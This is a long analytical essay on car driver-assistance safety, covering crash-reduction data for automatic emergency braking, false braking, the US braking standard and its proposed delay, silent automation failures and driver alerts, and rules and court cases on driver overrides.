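Some older cars only warned the driver, so researchers could compare them with cars that also braked. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found in 2017 that cars with a warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with neither system. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports that a later IIHS study found a 43% reduction for pickups with automatic braking.

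A much larger 2022 study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, found that a warning alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16%, and a warning with automatic braking reduced them by 49%. Inagaki and Sheridan's probability model predicts this order, since a warning works only if the driver responds. The size of the gap is less certain, because the cars that only warned were often different models with different buyers.

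Newer data can't separate the effect of automatic braking from that of the warning. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) reports, as its main result, that the two together reduced crashes where the car runs into the one ahead by 49%. Every car in the study with emergency braking also had a warning, and too few newer models had only a warning to justify analyzing them separately.

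### What the 49% measures

The 2025 study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. PARTS did not know how far each car had been driven, so it used crashes in which a car was hit from behind to estimate exposure to traffic. If emergency braking doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind, cars that are hit equally often have presumably had about the same exposure.

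Cars with emergency braking ran into another vehicle 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was therefore 58% lower for cars with emergency braking. After PARTS adjusted for differences such as driver age, weather, speed limit and vehicle type, the reduction was 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). PARTS made a further correction from the 2020 models onwards, because newer cars also crash less for reasons unrelated to their brakes.

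The narrow interval accounts only for chance variation. Careful people may have been more likely to buy cars with emergency braking when it was an optional extra, which would make the system look more effective than it is. The estimate could also be too low, because PARTS knew which cars had the system but not whether it was switched on. If some drivers had turned it off, a working system prevents more than 49% of these crashes.

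The estimate rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. It was lower in the dark, on wet roads and on bends, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large lorry.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55% reduction in crashes with at least a moderate injury, but only a 42% reduction in those with a serious or fatal one. This is a little surprising, since even late braking slows the impact and should turn some serious crashes into minor ones. The closing speeds in the worst crashes may be too high for the system to handle, but speed is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the January study found that emergency braking worked less well on roads with lower speed limits.

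Pedestrian emergency braking has a much weaker record. PARTS estimated in January that it reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%. A car that brakes falsely for a pedestrian creates the same danger of a rear-end collision as one that brakes falsely for a lorry, but pedestrian braking has less benefit to offset that danger.

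### Braking for nothing

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 owners complained over nine months that their cars had braked for no reason. None had reported a crash. NHTSA also began investigating Hondas that month. When it upgraded the Honda investigation in 2024, the investigation covered nearly three million cars, with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Honda suggested that some owners had not understood the system's limitations. Software faults can also cause false braking. In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because an update had broken the communication between two computer chips, which could set off the brakes.

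Complaints can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Most people who experience a false intervention probably never report it, and some who report one may have missed a real danger that the car detected. A better measure is how often cars with automatic emergency braking get hit from behind, because that is the main harm expected from unnecessary braking.

In Cicchino's early results, cars with both a warning and automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often than cars with neither. If that were generally true, the method behind the 49% figure would also be flawed. PARTS treats being hit from behind as a sign of exposure to traffic, so extra crashes of this kind would make emergency braking look more effective than it is.

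PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) avoids the problem by using the distance each car travelled. It covers 8.6 million vehicles, made up of one small SUV model and one pickup model from each of nine manufacturers. Per mile, vehicles with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often than those without it, and were hit from behind 6% less often, with an interval of 1% to 10%. When PARTS analysed the vehicles individually instead of in groups, the second interval widened to between 14% less often and 3% more often.

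### Benefits and harm on one scale

These figures make it possible to compare the two effects directly. In the mileage study, vehicles without emergency braking ran into another vehicle about 220 times per billion miles and were hit from behind about 443 times. If emergency braking halves the first number, it prevents 110 crashes per billion miles. The overall result then depends on what happens to the second number:

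| Effect on being hit from behind | Change in running into others | Change in being hit from behind | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% less often (PARTS's estimate) | −110 | −27 | −137 |
| 3% more often (the worst case in PARTS's wider interval) | −110 | +13 | −97 |
| 20% more often (Cicchino's early result) | −110 | +89 | −21 |

Emergency braking prevents more crashes than it causes in all three cases, but only narrowly in the last. The PARTS figures seem preferable because they cover newer cars and count crashes per mile. Cicchino counted crashes per year of insurance, which makes cars that people drive further look more dangerous. PARTS also cites a study in which pickups with emergency braking were hit from behind less often than those without it.

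The comparison still has gaps. PARTS had no information about who drove those miles or on what roads. If the cars with emergency braking were used in traffic where they were 10% less likely to be hit, a 4% increase caused by the system would look like a 6% reduction. The figures for being hit from behind also include crashes after necessary interventions as well as false ones. PARTS's crash definitions cover only collisions between two vehicles, so pile-ups are missing.

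Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often cars brake falsely, but we can calculate how often they would have to do so to cancel the benefit. Preventing 110 crashes per billion miles means preventing one every nine million miles. If one false intervention in 100 led to a crash, the benefit would disappear once each car braked falsely every 91,000 miles, or about every seven and a half years at 12,000 miles a year. If only one in 1,000 led to a crash, the benefit would disappear once each car braked falsely every nine months. Many drivers would presumably want to switch off a system that braked falsely that often, even though it prevented as many crashes as it caused.

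PARTS would be well placed to collect these data, since its carmakers account for about 90% of new US car sales. But according to NHTSA's *PARTS*, an overview of the partnership, all members must agree on what to study, including the companies whose systems would look worst.

### The US braking standard

Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their US vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have done so. The promise set a low standard for these systems, which qualify if they slow the car by 16 km/h in one of two tests, run at 19 and 40 km/h, or by 8 km/h in both.

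Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is far more demanding. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, and at up to 80 km/h they must do so without any help from the driver. In the fastest tests, the driver also brakes, but not hard enough. Cars must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the system must operate at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for vehicles and 45 mph (about 73 km/h) for pedestrians. At the top of these ranges, it must brake but doesn't have to prevent the collision.

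Carmakers objected that the standard would lead to more false braking (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*). NHTSA clarified some details but rejected the other requests (NHTSA, 2024, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*). The carmakers have a point, because a car that must stop from a higher speed has to brake while more drivers could still steer away. But we can't tell from this how many more false interventions there would be, or whether they would outweigh the crashes prevented. By April 2026, a lawsuit and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether the standard would take effect (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

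4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* lists the standard's two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road workers use to cover holes, which a radar can mistake for an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two vehicles outside its path. The car passes if it adds less than 0.25 g of braking (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to any braking by the driver. These tests should catch a system with an obvious weakness, but they can't show whether a system brakes falsely once in 9,000 miles or once in 90,000.

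A car must also monitor its emergency braking system and tell the driver if the system stops working properly. This alert can come well before any danger, so it doesn't keep the car from acting quickly.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to postpone the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that cars detect a malfunction and alert the driver. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

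Safety groups want to keep the original compliance deadline. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) says the delay is unnecessary because the industry had over five years to prepare and 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. It also says the delay is hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to introduce self-driving cars sooner, since they also rely on automatic braking.

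The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers could meet the standard by 2029, because it includes systems that can do little more than the 2016 promise required. The comparison with self-driving cars isn't quite fair either, because they don't have to guess what a driver will do next, and that guessing is one of the main reasons for false braking.

But NHTSA's evidence doesn't fully justify the delay. Its tests found that current cars fail to avoid some collisions, which the standard is meant to change, but didn't show that better systems would brake unnecessarily. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety cites NHTSA's estimate that the standard would save hundreds of lives a year, so a two-year delay matters. If the difficulties are mainly at high speed and in the dark, the agency could postpone the requirements for those conditions and keep the 2029 deadline for the rest.

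### Why steering is different

Automatic emergency steering could prevent some high-speed crashes that braking cannot. At 100 km/h, a car between 1.7 and 0.9 seconds from an obstacle can no longer stop in time but can still steer around it. An inattentive driver is unlikely to do so in under two seconds, so only the car could avoid the crash completely.

Swerving by mistake is much more dangerous than braking by mistake, though. A car that brakes for nothing stays in its lane, where the driver behind should have left a gap and may have emergency braking too. If the computer corrects its mistake by releasing the brakes after half a second, the car has only lost some speed. A car that swerves for nothing may enter the path of an oncoming lorry or a cyclist who had no reason to expect it. After half a second it is already moving sideways and has to steer back. In the simulator experiment by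 Bhardwaj and colleagues, all eight false swerves ended in a collision when the driver's steering was disconnected.

If a crash counts as 100 units of harm and false braking as 5, as in the earlier braking example, braking is better than doing nothing once the danger is about 5% likely. If a false swerve counts as 50, the car should wait until the danger is 33% likely before it steers. These numbers are invented, but a false swerve almost certainly does several times as much harm as false braking. The car must also establish that the space beside it is empty and will stay empty, and it can get this wrong too.

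Emergency steering has no record comparable to that of emergency braking. The closest evidence is for lane keeping, which makes smaller and gentler corrections. PARTS found in January 2025 that cars with lane keeping had 5% fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes than cars without any lane system, with an interval of 3% to 8%. The reduction was 4% for cars that also had continuous lane centring, and 2% for cars with only a warning, though the 2% could be due to chance. Drivers often switch lane keeping off, so it may prevent a larger share of these crashes when it is on.

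Those results also omit the most important harm that lane keeping could cause, which is steering a car into the vehicle beside it. PARTS left out sideswipes and other crashes between vehicles in different lanes because police records didn't show which vehicle had left its lane first.

Until somebody measures that harm, a car should brake before it steers. Braking makes any collision slower, including one that a bad swerve causes. The car should steer out of its lane only if braking can't prevent a serious crash and the sensors have confirmed that there is room, not merely failed to detect anything there. Even then, the manoeuvre may fail if a startled driver holds the wheel straight.

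## What is lost when the car does not tell the driver?

A startled driver may hold the wheel straight during a correct swerve because they don't know what the car is doing. The car can alert them without delaying its response, by sounding a tone as it brakes and explaining what happened once it is stable again. Urgency alone therefore never justifies failing to alert the driver.

A car may fail to alert the driver to a fault because its designers chose not to report it, or because the car didn't detect it. Better rules about when to alert drivers can fix only the first problem, but experiments on the second, which researchers call silent failure, show how drivers cope without an alert.

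### Lane keeping that stops without an alert

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, studied 30 drivers in a moving simulator that showed a motorway drive at 113 km/h. Six times on each of two drives, the automation silently switched off and the steering wheel moved by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to drift slightly. A symbol on the dashboard changed, but nothing drew attention to it. On one drive, people only had to watch the road and read words from roadside signs. On the other, they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

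The drivers took over after all 360 failures. They needed 1.5 seconds on average when only reading signs and 2.2 seconds when also using the touchscreen. (The article's text appears to assign these averages to the wrong drives, since it also states that the touchscreen slowed people down.) The car strayed into another lane after about 8% of the failures on the first drive and 20% on the second. Drivers reacted faster on bends, where the car visibly stopped following the road, but 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on bends.

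Eye tracking suggests that without an alert, drivers look at the road less after a failure. Among drivers without the touchscreen task, the share of fixations on the road fell from 75% before a failure to 64% in the two seconds after it, while the share on the area around the dashboard display and steering wheel rose from 19% to 33%. They were presumably checking whether the car was still steering, which they could have learned from a distinctive sound without looking.

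These response times are probably shorter than they would be in everyday driving, because the drivers knew that the automation would fail, and it did so every few minutes. Their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds at the first failure to 1.6 seconds at the third.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, varied how quickly a failure became dangerous. Twenty people supervised a simulated car on a bend at 29 km/h. A steering error would take it off the road in anything from about two to 20 seconds unless they took over. The average results fit a simple line, with times in seconds:

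time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at the failure

The average driver takes over after 0.95 seconds when two seconds are available, leaving 1.05, and after 4.15 seconds when seven are available, leaving 2.85. A slower drift is therefore safer, but drivers use nearly two-thirds of each extra second before they respond, perhaps because a small error takes longer to notice. Listening for particular letters in a stream of speech delayed their response by about another tenth of a second.

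The participants left the road in only about one trial in 400. To estimate what might happen on real roads, Mole and colleagues assumed that a driver needs at least half a second to steer back. If a car at 113 km/h stops steering on a gentle motorway bend, it leaves its lane after 2.7 seconds. By the formula, the driver has 1.3 seconds left to steer back, which is enough, but a driver who reacts one second later has only 0.3 seconds, less than the assumed minimum.

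The full model, which allows for differences between drivers and between failures, predicts that at best about one failure in 100 ends with the car outside the lane. With the extra second of delay, more than 75% end that way in the examples. I put little weight on the exact percentages, which come from 20 young people on an empty road, but a small delay clearly matters when time is so short.

Without an alert, some drivers don't respond at all. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020), automation drove towards a fallen tree without alerting participants, who were doing a memory task on a laptop and had about five seconds to respond. Ten of the 13 who kept their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with two of the 13 who kept a hand on it. Both groups looked away about equally often, so holding the wheel may have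 reminded people that they could steer. The evidence is mixed, though. On a test track, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer earlier or prevent every crash.

### Displays that leave out the failure

Real cars have symbols that show whether they can detect the lane markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliable these symbols are in 13 models from Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda, using 39,800 seconds of difficult driving. There was no definitive record of when a car could detect the markings, so the researchers compared the symbol with a separate windscreen camera and the driver's steering. They then used a statistical model to estimate, from how well the three agreed, when the markings were hard to detect.

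The symbol showed a lost lane in only 47% of those seconds. It never changed in half of the episodes in which the separate camera had low confidence for at least two seconds. The Honda model's symbol showed a lost lane in 79% of the difficult seconds, while the symbols in the Toyota and Hyundai groups did so in fewer than half. The cars travelled on different roads, so this isn't a fair ranking, but it suggests that manufacturers could make the symbol show lost lanes more often.

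The missing reports mattered most when the driver was hardly steering. When the symbol showed a detected lane but the separate camera had low confidence, the car's position varied by more than 50 cm over the next three seconds in 46% of cases. When both indicated that the lane was visible, this happened in 6%. After adjustment for speed and road shape, the variation was still about 60% larger. Some of this difference may be measurement error, because the same camera also measured the car's position. But the difference was about as large in daylight and on clear markings, where the camera's readings should be better.

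A more accurate symbol might not help much on its own, because drivers may not notice a small symbol. Once Yang and colleagues accounted for the steering that the road required, they found that drivers were no more likely to steer hard after a report of a lost lane.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 48 drivers in a simulator one of four windscreen displays: nothing extra, boxes around the objects the car had detected, a line showing its planned path, or both. Each driver met six hazards that the car had missed, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. No alert sounded. The only clues from the displays were the lack of a box around the hazard or a planned path that ran through it.

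Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed. They reported better awareness with boxes alone than with no display or with boxes and a path together. Showing the path increased trust, which does not help when the driver needs to stop the car from hitting someone. The displays had no detectable direct effect on whether drivers took over, although drivers who reported better awareness did so more often. These results tentatively support showing drivers what the car has detected rather than everything it is computing, but there were only 12 people per display.

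### Faults hidden by successful correction

As Bainbridge warned, automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Donald Norman, a design researcher, addressed the same problem in *The ‘problem’ with automation* (1990). He thought the trouble with many automated systems was inadequate feedback rather than too much automation.

One of his examples is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and dived 9.6 km before the crew recovered it. The crew knew about the engine problem but not how close the autopilot was to its limit.

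Norman compared an autopilot with a human co-pilot, who would probably have told the captain that the aircraft needed more and more correction. The captain would then have had time to investigate while the aircraft was still flying normally.

A lane-keeping system that corrects for the sideways pull of a soft tyre could reach its limit just as abruptly. Suppose its motor can apply at most 3 newton metres to the steering wheel, and the correction grows by 0.3 newton metres every minute. After ten minutes the car begins to drift, and the driver must suddenly supply the whole correction, which takes as much force as holding up 1.6 kg at the rim of the wheel.

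An alert when the motor reached half its limit would give the driver five minutes instead. Many cars have tyre-pressure sensors that would detect this fault sooner. But a dragging brake or a misaligned wheel can also pull a car sideways, so it makes sense to monitor the size of the correction as well as each part that might cause it. The car should alert the driver when an unusual correction persists or grows, since a gust of wind can briefly require a large one.

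### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The crashes had several causes, which don't all apply equally to cars.

MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. A car that brakes hard because of one mistaken radar reading has the same weakness, and a second type of sensor can often expose the error.

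It also **activated repeatedly**. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. The captain of the Indonesian flight countered it more than 20 times. A lane-keeping system that follows old markings through roadworks could likewise pull at the wheel again after every correction, though a driver can usually overpower it.

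Pilots lacked information about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of their manuals. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft. The Indonesian crew had many other alerts, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, but none identified the cause. Drivers are probably worse off in this respect because they get no training on each model.

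**Recovery was also hard.** Pilots had to switch off the electric motor that moved the tail surface and then turn a wheel by hand. The Ethiopian crew switched the motor off, but at their speed the wheel was too hard to turn. This problem applies least to cars, because a driver can often slow down and stop while working out what is wrong. However, a false swerve may leave no time to recover.

Before the second crash, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and the switches, so missing information alone can't explain that crash. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and never push harder than pilots could counter. Pilots needed to know about MCAS, but telling them would have been a poor substitute for these changes.

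### The case for silence

Alerts take some of the driver's attention even when they are correct. If most are wrong or useless, drivers may ignore them or switch the system off, and then they miss the useful ones too.

This seems to have happened with lane warnings. In a study published in 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked 983 cars that owners had brought to dealers for servicing. Front-crash systems were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane systems were on in only 51%. One likely reason is that drivers often set off lane warnings by harmlessly crossing a line without indicating, while front-crash alerts are rarer and more often concern a danger the driver can see.

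A quieter warning can therefore prevent more crashes than a more sensitive one. Suppose a sensitive warning would prevent 10% of lane-departure crashes if every driver used it, but only 51% leave it on. It would then prevent about 5% of those crashes. A quieter warning that would prevent 7% if every driver used it, and that 93% leave on, would prevent about 6.5%.

The lane symbol shows how hard it would be to turn every status change into an alert. When it indicated a lost lane, the markings really were hard to detect only 30% of the time. By Yang and colleagues' estimates, in an hour of difficult driving the symbol would indicate a lost lane for about 12 minutes, wrongly for about eight of them, and miss about four minutes of real difficulty. If the markings were hard to detect only 5% of the time, as might happen on better roads, about 87% of its lost-lane indications would be wrong. A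 chime attached to this signal would probably be unbearable, so the signal should be made more accurate before a chime is added.

Cabrall and colleagues make a bolder argument for silence. They argue that automation can't make drivers relax if they don't know it will take over when they look away. They built a system that took over in this way and compared a version that displayed its status with one that hid it. Drivers whose system hid its status believed they were driving an ordinary car.

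Hiding the status had no detectable effect on safety or distraction. Drivers looked away 55% of the time when the status was hidden and 53% when it was visible. But each drive lasted less than three minutes, which gave drivers little time to learn to rely on the system, so the experiment hardly tests the main argument for hiding it.

In 19 of the 45 collisions with obstacles under these backup systems, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't take control back from the automation. Collisions were about equally common with both versions, so this can't be blamed on secrecy. Still, a driver who doesn't know that the car can steer itself is unlikely to work out why the wheel isn't responding.

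Designers can tell drivers that a function exists without announcing every activation. Inagaki and Sheridan's example of protection that a driver never notices supports leaving activations unannounced, but not hiding the function itself. A driver whom the law holds responsible should know in advance what the car may do without asking.

### Explaining before, during or after

Explanations affect driving as well as trust. Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, gave drivers in a simulator a spoken message just before the car braked automatically. Drivers performed poorly when they heard only “The car is braking” and better when they heard only “Obstacle ahead”, which they preferred. Hearing both messages produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. The reason for braking is probably more useful than a description of the action because drivers can already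 feel the car braking.

In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du and colleagues compared explanations given before and after an automated car acted. The 32 participants trusted the car more when the explanation came first, though their anxiety and workload didn't differ. An earlier explanation is useful for a planned lane change, but in an emergency a spoken phrase could use up most of the time available, so the car should brake without waiting to finish it.

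While the car is acting, the driver can get some information from the feel of the controls. In the experiment by George and colleagues, drivers' comments suggested that they felt more in control when the car gently guided the steering in line with their intentions, and less in control when it resisted their steering. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. A driver can't tell from a push alone what caused it, so they may still need an explanation afterwards.

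An explanation that requires no action can wait for a convenient moment. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people rode as passengers in a simulated driverless car. One version of its voice assistant spoke immediately at every event. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event's importance and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found the selective version much less interruptive and its timing more appropriate, with no detectable difference in trust. They never had to take over, so the result supports delaying explanations but not delaying a warning to a driver who must act.

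More trust makes people safer only if the car is trustworthy, so the higher trust reported in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a 2023 simulator study with 30 drivers, is not necessarily a benefit. Feng also points out that drivers can rate information about a takeover more highly without understanding the road any better. Researchers should therefore test explanations by what drivers do when the car next fails, including when it doesn't report the failure.

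### When the car should tell the driver

The timing of notice should depend on how soon the driver could use the information and what they could do with it:

| What has happened | When to tell the driver | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| The driver must act soon | As early as the car can do so reliably | What to do, then why if there is time |
| The car is braking or steering in an emergency | As the action starts, with the reason once the car is stable | A simple signal first, then what the car detected |
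| The car is compensating for a growing problem | Well before it reaches its limit | What it is correcting and whether this is getting worse |
| A backup has taken over and the car drives normally | At the next calm moment, and again before the next trip | What has failed and whether the car needs a repair |
| The car prepared to act but didn't need to | No alert | Nothing, unless it keeps happening |

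The emergency signal is worth having even if the driver has no time to respond to it. It shows a driver whose hands are on the wheel that the car is acting deliberately, which may reduce the urge to fight the car, though probably not every time.

The car should also keep a record that the driver can read later. Inagaki notes that drivers see emergency systems operate too rarely to form an accurate idea of what they do. An entry might read: “18:42. Braked for a stationary vehicle. You pressed the accelerator and braking stopped.” If the road had been clear, the driver would learn that the system can brake for a vehicle that isn't there, and could show a mechanic the entry.

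A record helps the next driver too. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same problem, and the crew landed safely after using the cut-out switches. Their report didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know that using them had helped. People who share a family car or pick up a hire car are in a similar position, and they are even less likely to leave each other notes.

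Manufacturers can already reconstruct some events almost second by second, as Xiaomi's log of the SU7 crash shows, so the main task is to make this data readable. The record can't list a hazard that the car never detected, but it could flag times when the driver braked or swerved hard and the car had detected nothing. This might reveal a silent failure before it caused a crash.

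## Do drivers' overrides prevent crashes or cause them?

An override can prevent a crash when the driver has noticed the car making a mistake, but it can cause one when the car is responding correctly and the driver is wrong. Most overrides probably do neither, because the driver only wants to go a little faster or brake a little earlier. A car often can't distinguish these cases when the driver presses a pedal or turns the wheel, so regulators and engineers have to decide in advance what a driver must do to overrule it.

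### What a driver has to do

Braking is the easiest driver input to accept because unnecessary braking usually does less harm than unnecessary acceleration or steering. Under both UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping, and UN Regulation 171, for assistance systems, a driver who brakes harder than the car takes over control of its speed. If a driver presses the accelerator hard enough to request more acceleration than an assistance system is providing, Regulation 171 requires the car to provide it. Regulation 157 allows manufacturers to accept accelerator input but doesn't require them to, and the input must not make the car break the regulation's other requirements, such as its minimum following distance.

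UN steering rules limit how much force a driver should need to override steering assistance, but set a minimum for overriding automated lane keeping. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, requires that drivers can override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. The 2017 version, reproduced in the Australian Government's *Vehicle Standard (Australian Design Rule 90/00)* (2018), says that overriding lane keeping must not take more than 50 newtons at the steering wheel, about the force needed to hold up 5 kg. Regulation 171 sets the same maximum. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, instead requires a minimum force and duration, to stop drivers from overriding the car by accident. The difference makes sense because drivers using assistance should be watching the road, but those using automated lane keeping may be doing something else, such as reaching for a bag on the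 back seat.

Regulation 157 also requires the minimum force for an override to depend on whether the driver is attentive. The car counts drivers as attentive if their eyes are mainly on the road, they are looking at the mirrors, or their head is turned mainly towards the driving task. An override should therefore take less force when a driver who is looking ahead steers around a fallen ladder than when an inattentive driver's elbow catches the wheel. The regulation lets the manufacturer set the actual forces, and it relies on the kind of camera evidence that gave Ford's system a false result in Philadelphia.

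Europe's speed assistance, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires in new cars, gives way more readily than any of these systems. It can alert a driver who exceeds the speed limit, for example by pushing back through the accelerator, but it must leave the driver able to go faster. The main rules compare like this:

| Rule | What overrides the car | Limits on the override | What happens afterwards |
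|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79, lane keeping (2017 text) | Deliberate steering | It must not take more than 50 newtons | The driver can also switch the system off with a single action, and it stays off until the driver switches it back on |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping (2023 text) | Steering, harder braking and, if the manufacturer allows it, the accelerator | Steering must exceed a force and duration that depend on the driver's attentiveness; the car may suppress any input that would cause an imminent collision | The system switches off if the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise a firm press on a pedal starts a takeover request |
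| UN Regulation 171, assistance systems (2024 text) | Steering, harder braking or stronger acceleration | Steering must not take more than 50 newtons | Speed control returns after the driver accelerates, but after braking only if the driver asks for it |
| EU speed assistance (in force in August 2026) | The accelerator | The system must not prevent the driver from exceeding the limit | The driver can switch it off, but it comes back on at the next start |

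The button for switching off automated lane keeping must resist accidental use, for example by needing a double press. The car must also make sure that the driver is steering when the system switches off, because a driver who presses the button with both hands off the wheel could otherwise leave nobody steering. For the same reason, if the driver brakes without touching the wheel, the car slows down but the system keeps steering.

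### When the car may refuse

The introduction to Regulation 157 says that the driver can override the system "at any time", but a later clause lets the car reduce or suppress any input that would create a risk of imminent collision, defined as one the car couldn't avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. If a driver accelerates towards a stationary queue at 120 km/h, the clause could apply from 111 metres away, or a little over three seconds before impact. The car may also delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger, so replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction, as the UK proposed, wouldn't make the sentence entirely accurate either.

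This clause permits what Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection, but doesn't require it. One manufacturer could block an input that another obeys, and a driver who often hires different cars would have no way of knowing which cars block it. The regulation requires the car to record that it suppressed an input, but doesn't separately require it to tell the driver at the time, although a light must come on if the suppression is part of an emergency manoeuvre.

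When the system switches off, its active symbol goes out and a sound follows, unless a takeover request with a sound has just been given. The sound is needed because people are bad at noticing that a light has gone out. The car must not then switch to a lesser form of continuous assistance, which could leave drivers unsure whether they or the car is steering. It may keep correcting the steering for a while as it gradually reduces its help. Emergency braking and stability control stay on throughout.

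Assistance systems leave more room for confusion. Under Regulation 171, a system can remain in its "active" mode while the driver overrides it, as long as the driver's input has priority. The regulation's list of what the car must tell the driver includes failures and planned manoeuvres, but not an override in progress. A driver with a foot resting on the accelerator could therefore see the system displayed as active when it is no longer controlling the speed.

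### The Katy and Key Largo crashes

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, went straight through a junction where its road ended and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance system, but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph limit.

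Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room was actually being*, reports that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. According to the article, NTSB's finding that the driver pressed the accelerator suggests the software was not to blame. The driver's statement and the finding can both be true, because an assistance system can be on while the accelerator overrides it. The article's headline says a human was steering, but NTSB doesn't say who or what was steering, or why the driver pressed the pedal. The driver may have wanted to go fast, mistaken the accelerator for the brake or fallen ill. The investigation is continuing, and the findings may change.

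The reason affects what the car should have done. If the car started at the speed limit and gained 4 metres per second every second, it took about 4.5 seconds and 100 metres to reach 113 km/h. That is enough time for a car to limit its acceleration and check whether the driver means to continue.

Asking the driver to release the accelerator and press it again would be a poor way to check that they mean to accelerate, because a driver who has mistaken it for the brake may also release it and press again when the car doesn't slow down. A button on the steering wheel would be better, since a driver who has confused the pedals is unlikely to press the button. Drivers with a good reason to accelerate would lose a second or so, which could matter when joining a motorway but hardly ever on a residential street that is about to end.

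In an earlier crash, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, the driver was also overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. Autopilot was still steering the Tesla Model S but no longer controlled its speed. The driver dropped a phone and looked down for it, and the car ran through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring the man with her.

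In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been speeding and had overridden the system, and asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. The trial judge refused in February 2026.

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can't count on an override to end its responsibility, though a verdict isn't an engineering finding. The driver testified to expecting the car to brake for an obstacle. The mistake was understandable because the car was still steering and so seemed to be driving itself.

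If the car had stopped steering as soon as the driver pressed the accelerator, the situation would have been clearer, but no one would have been steering while the driver looked for the phone. Regulation 157's approach is better because a firm press on the accelerator starts a takeover request while the car continues to steer, so the driver learns that something has changed before losing any help.

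The UN rules don't apply in Texas or Florida, and most of them would not have limited the accelerator in either crash. Regulation 171 requires the car to respond to the accelerator, and Europe's speed assistance must let the driver exceed the speed limit. Regulation 157 could have limited the accelerator, but it covers only motorway-type roads.

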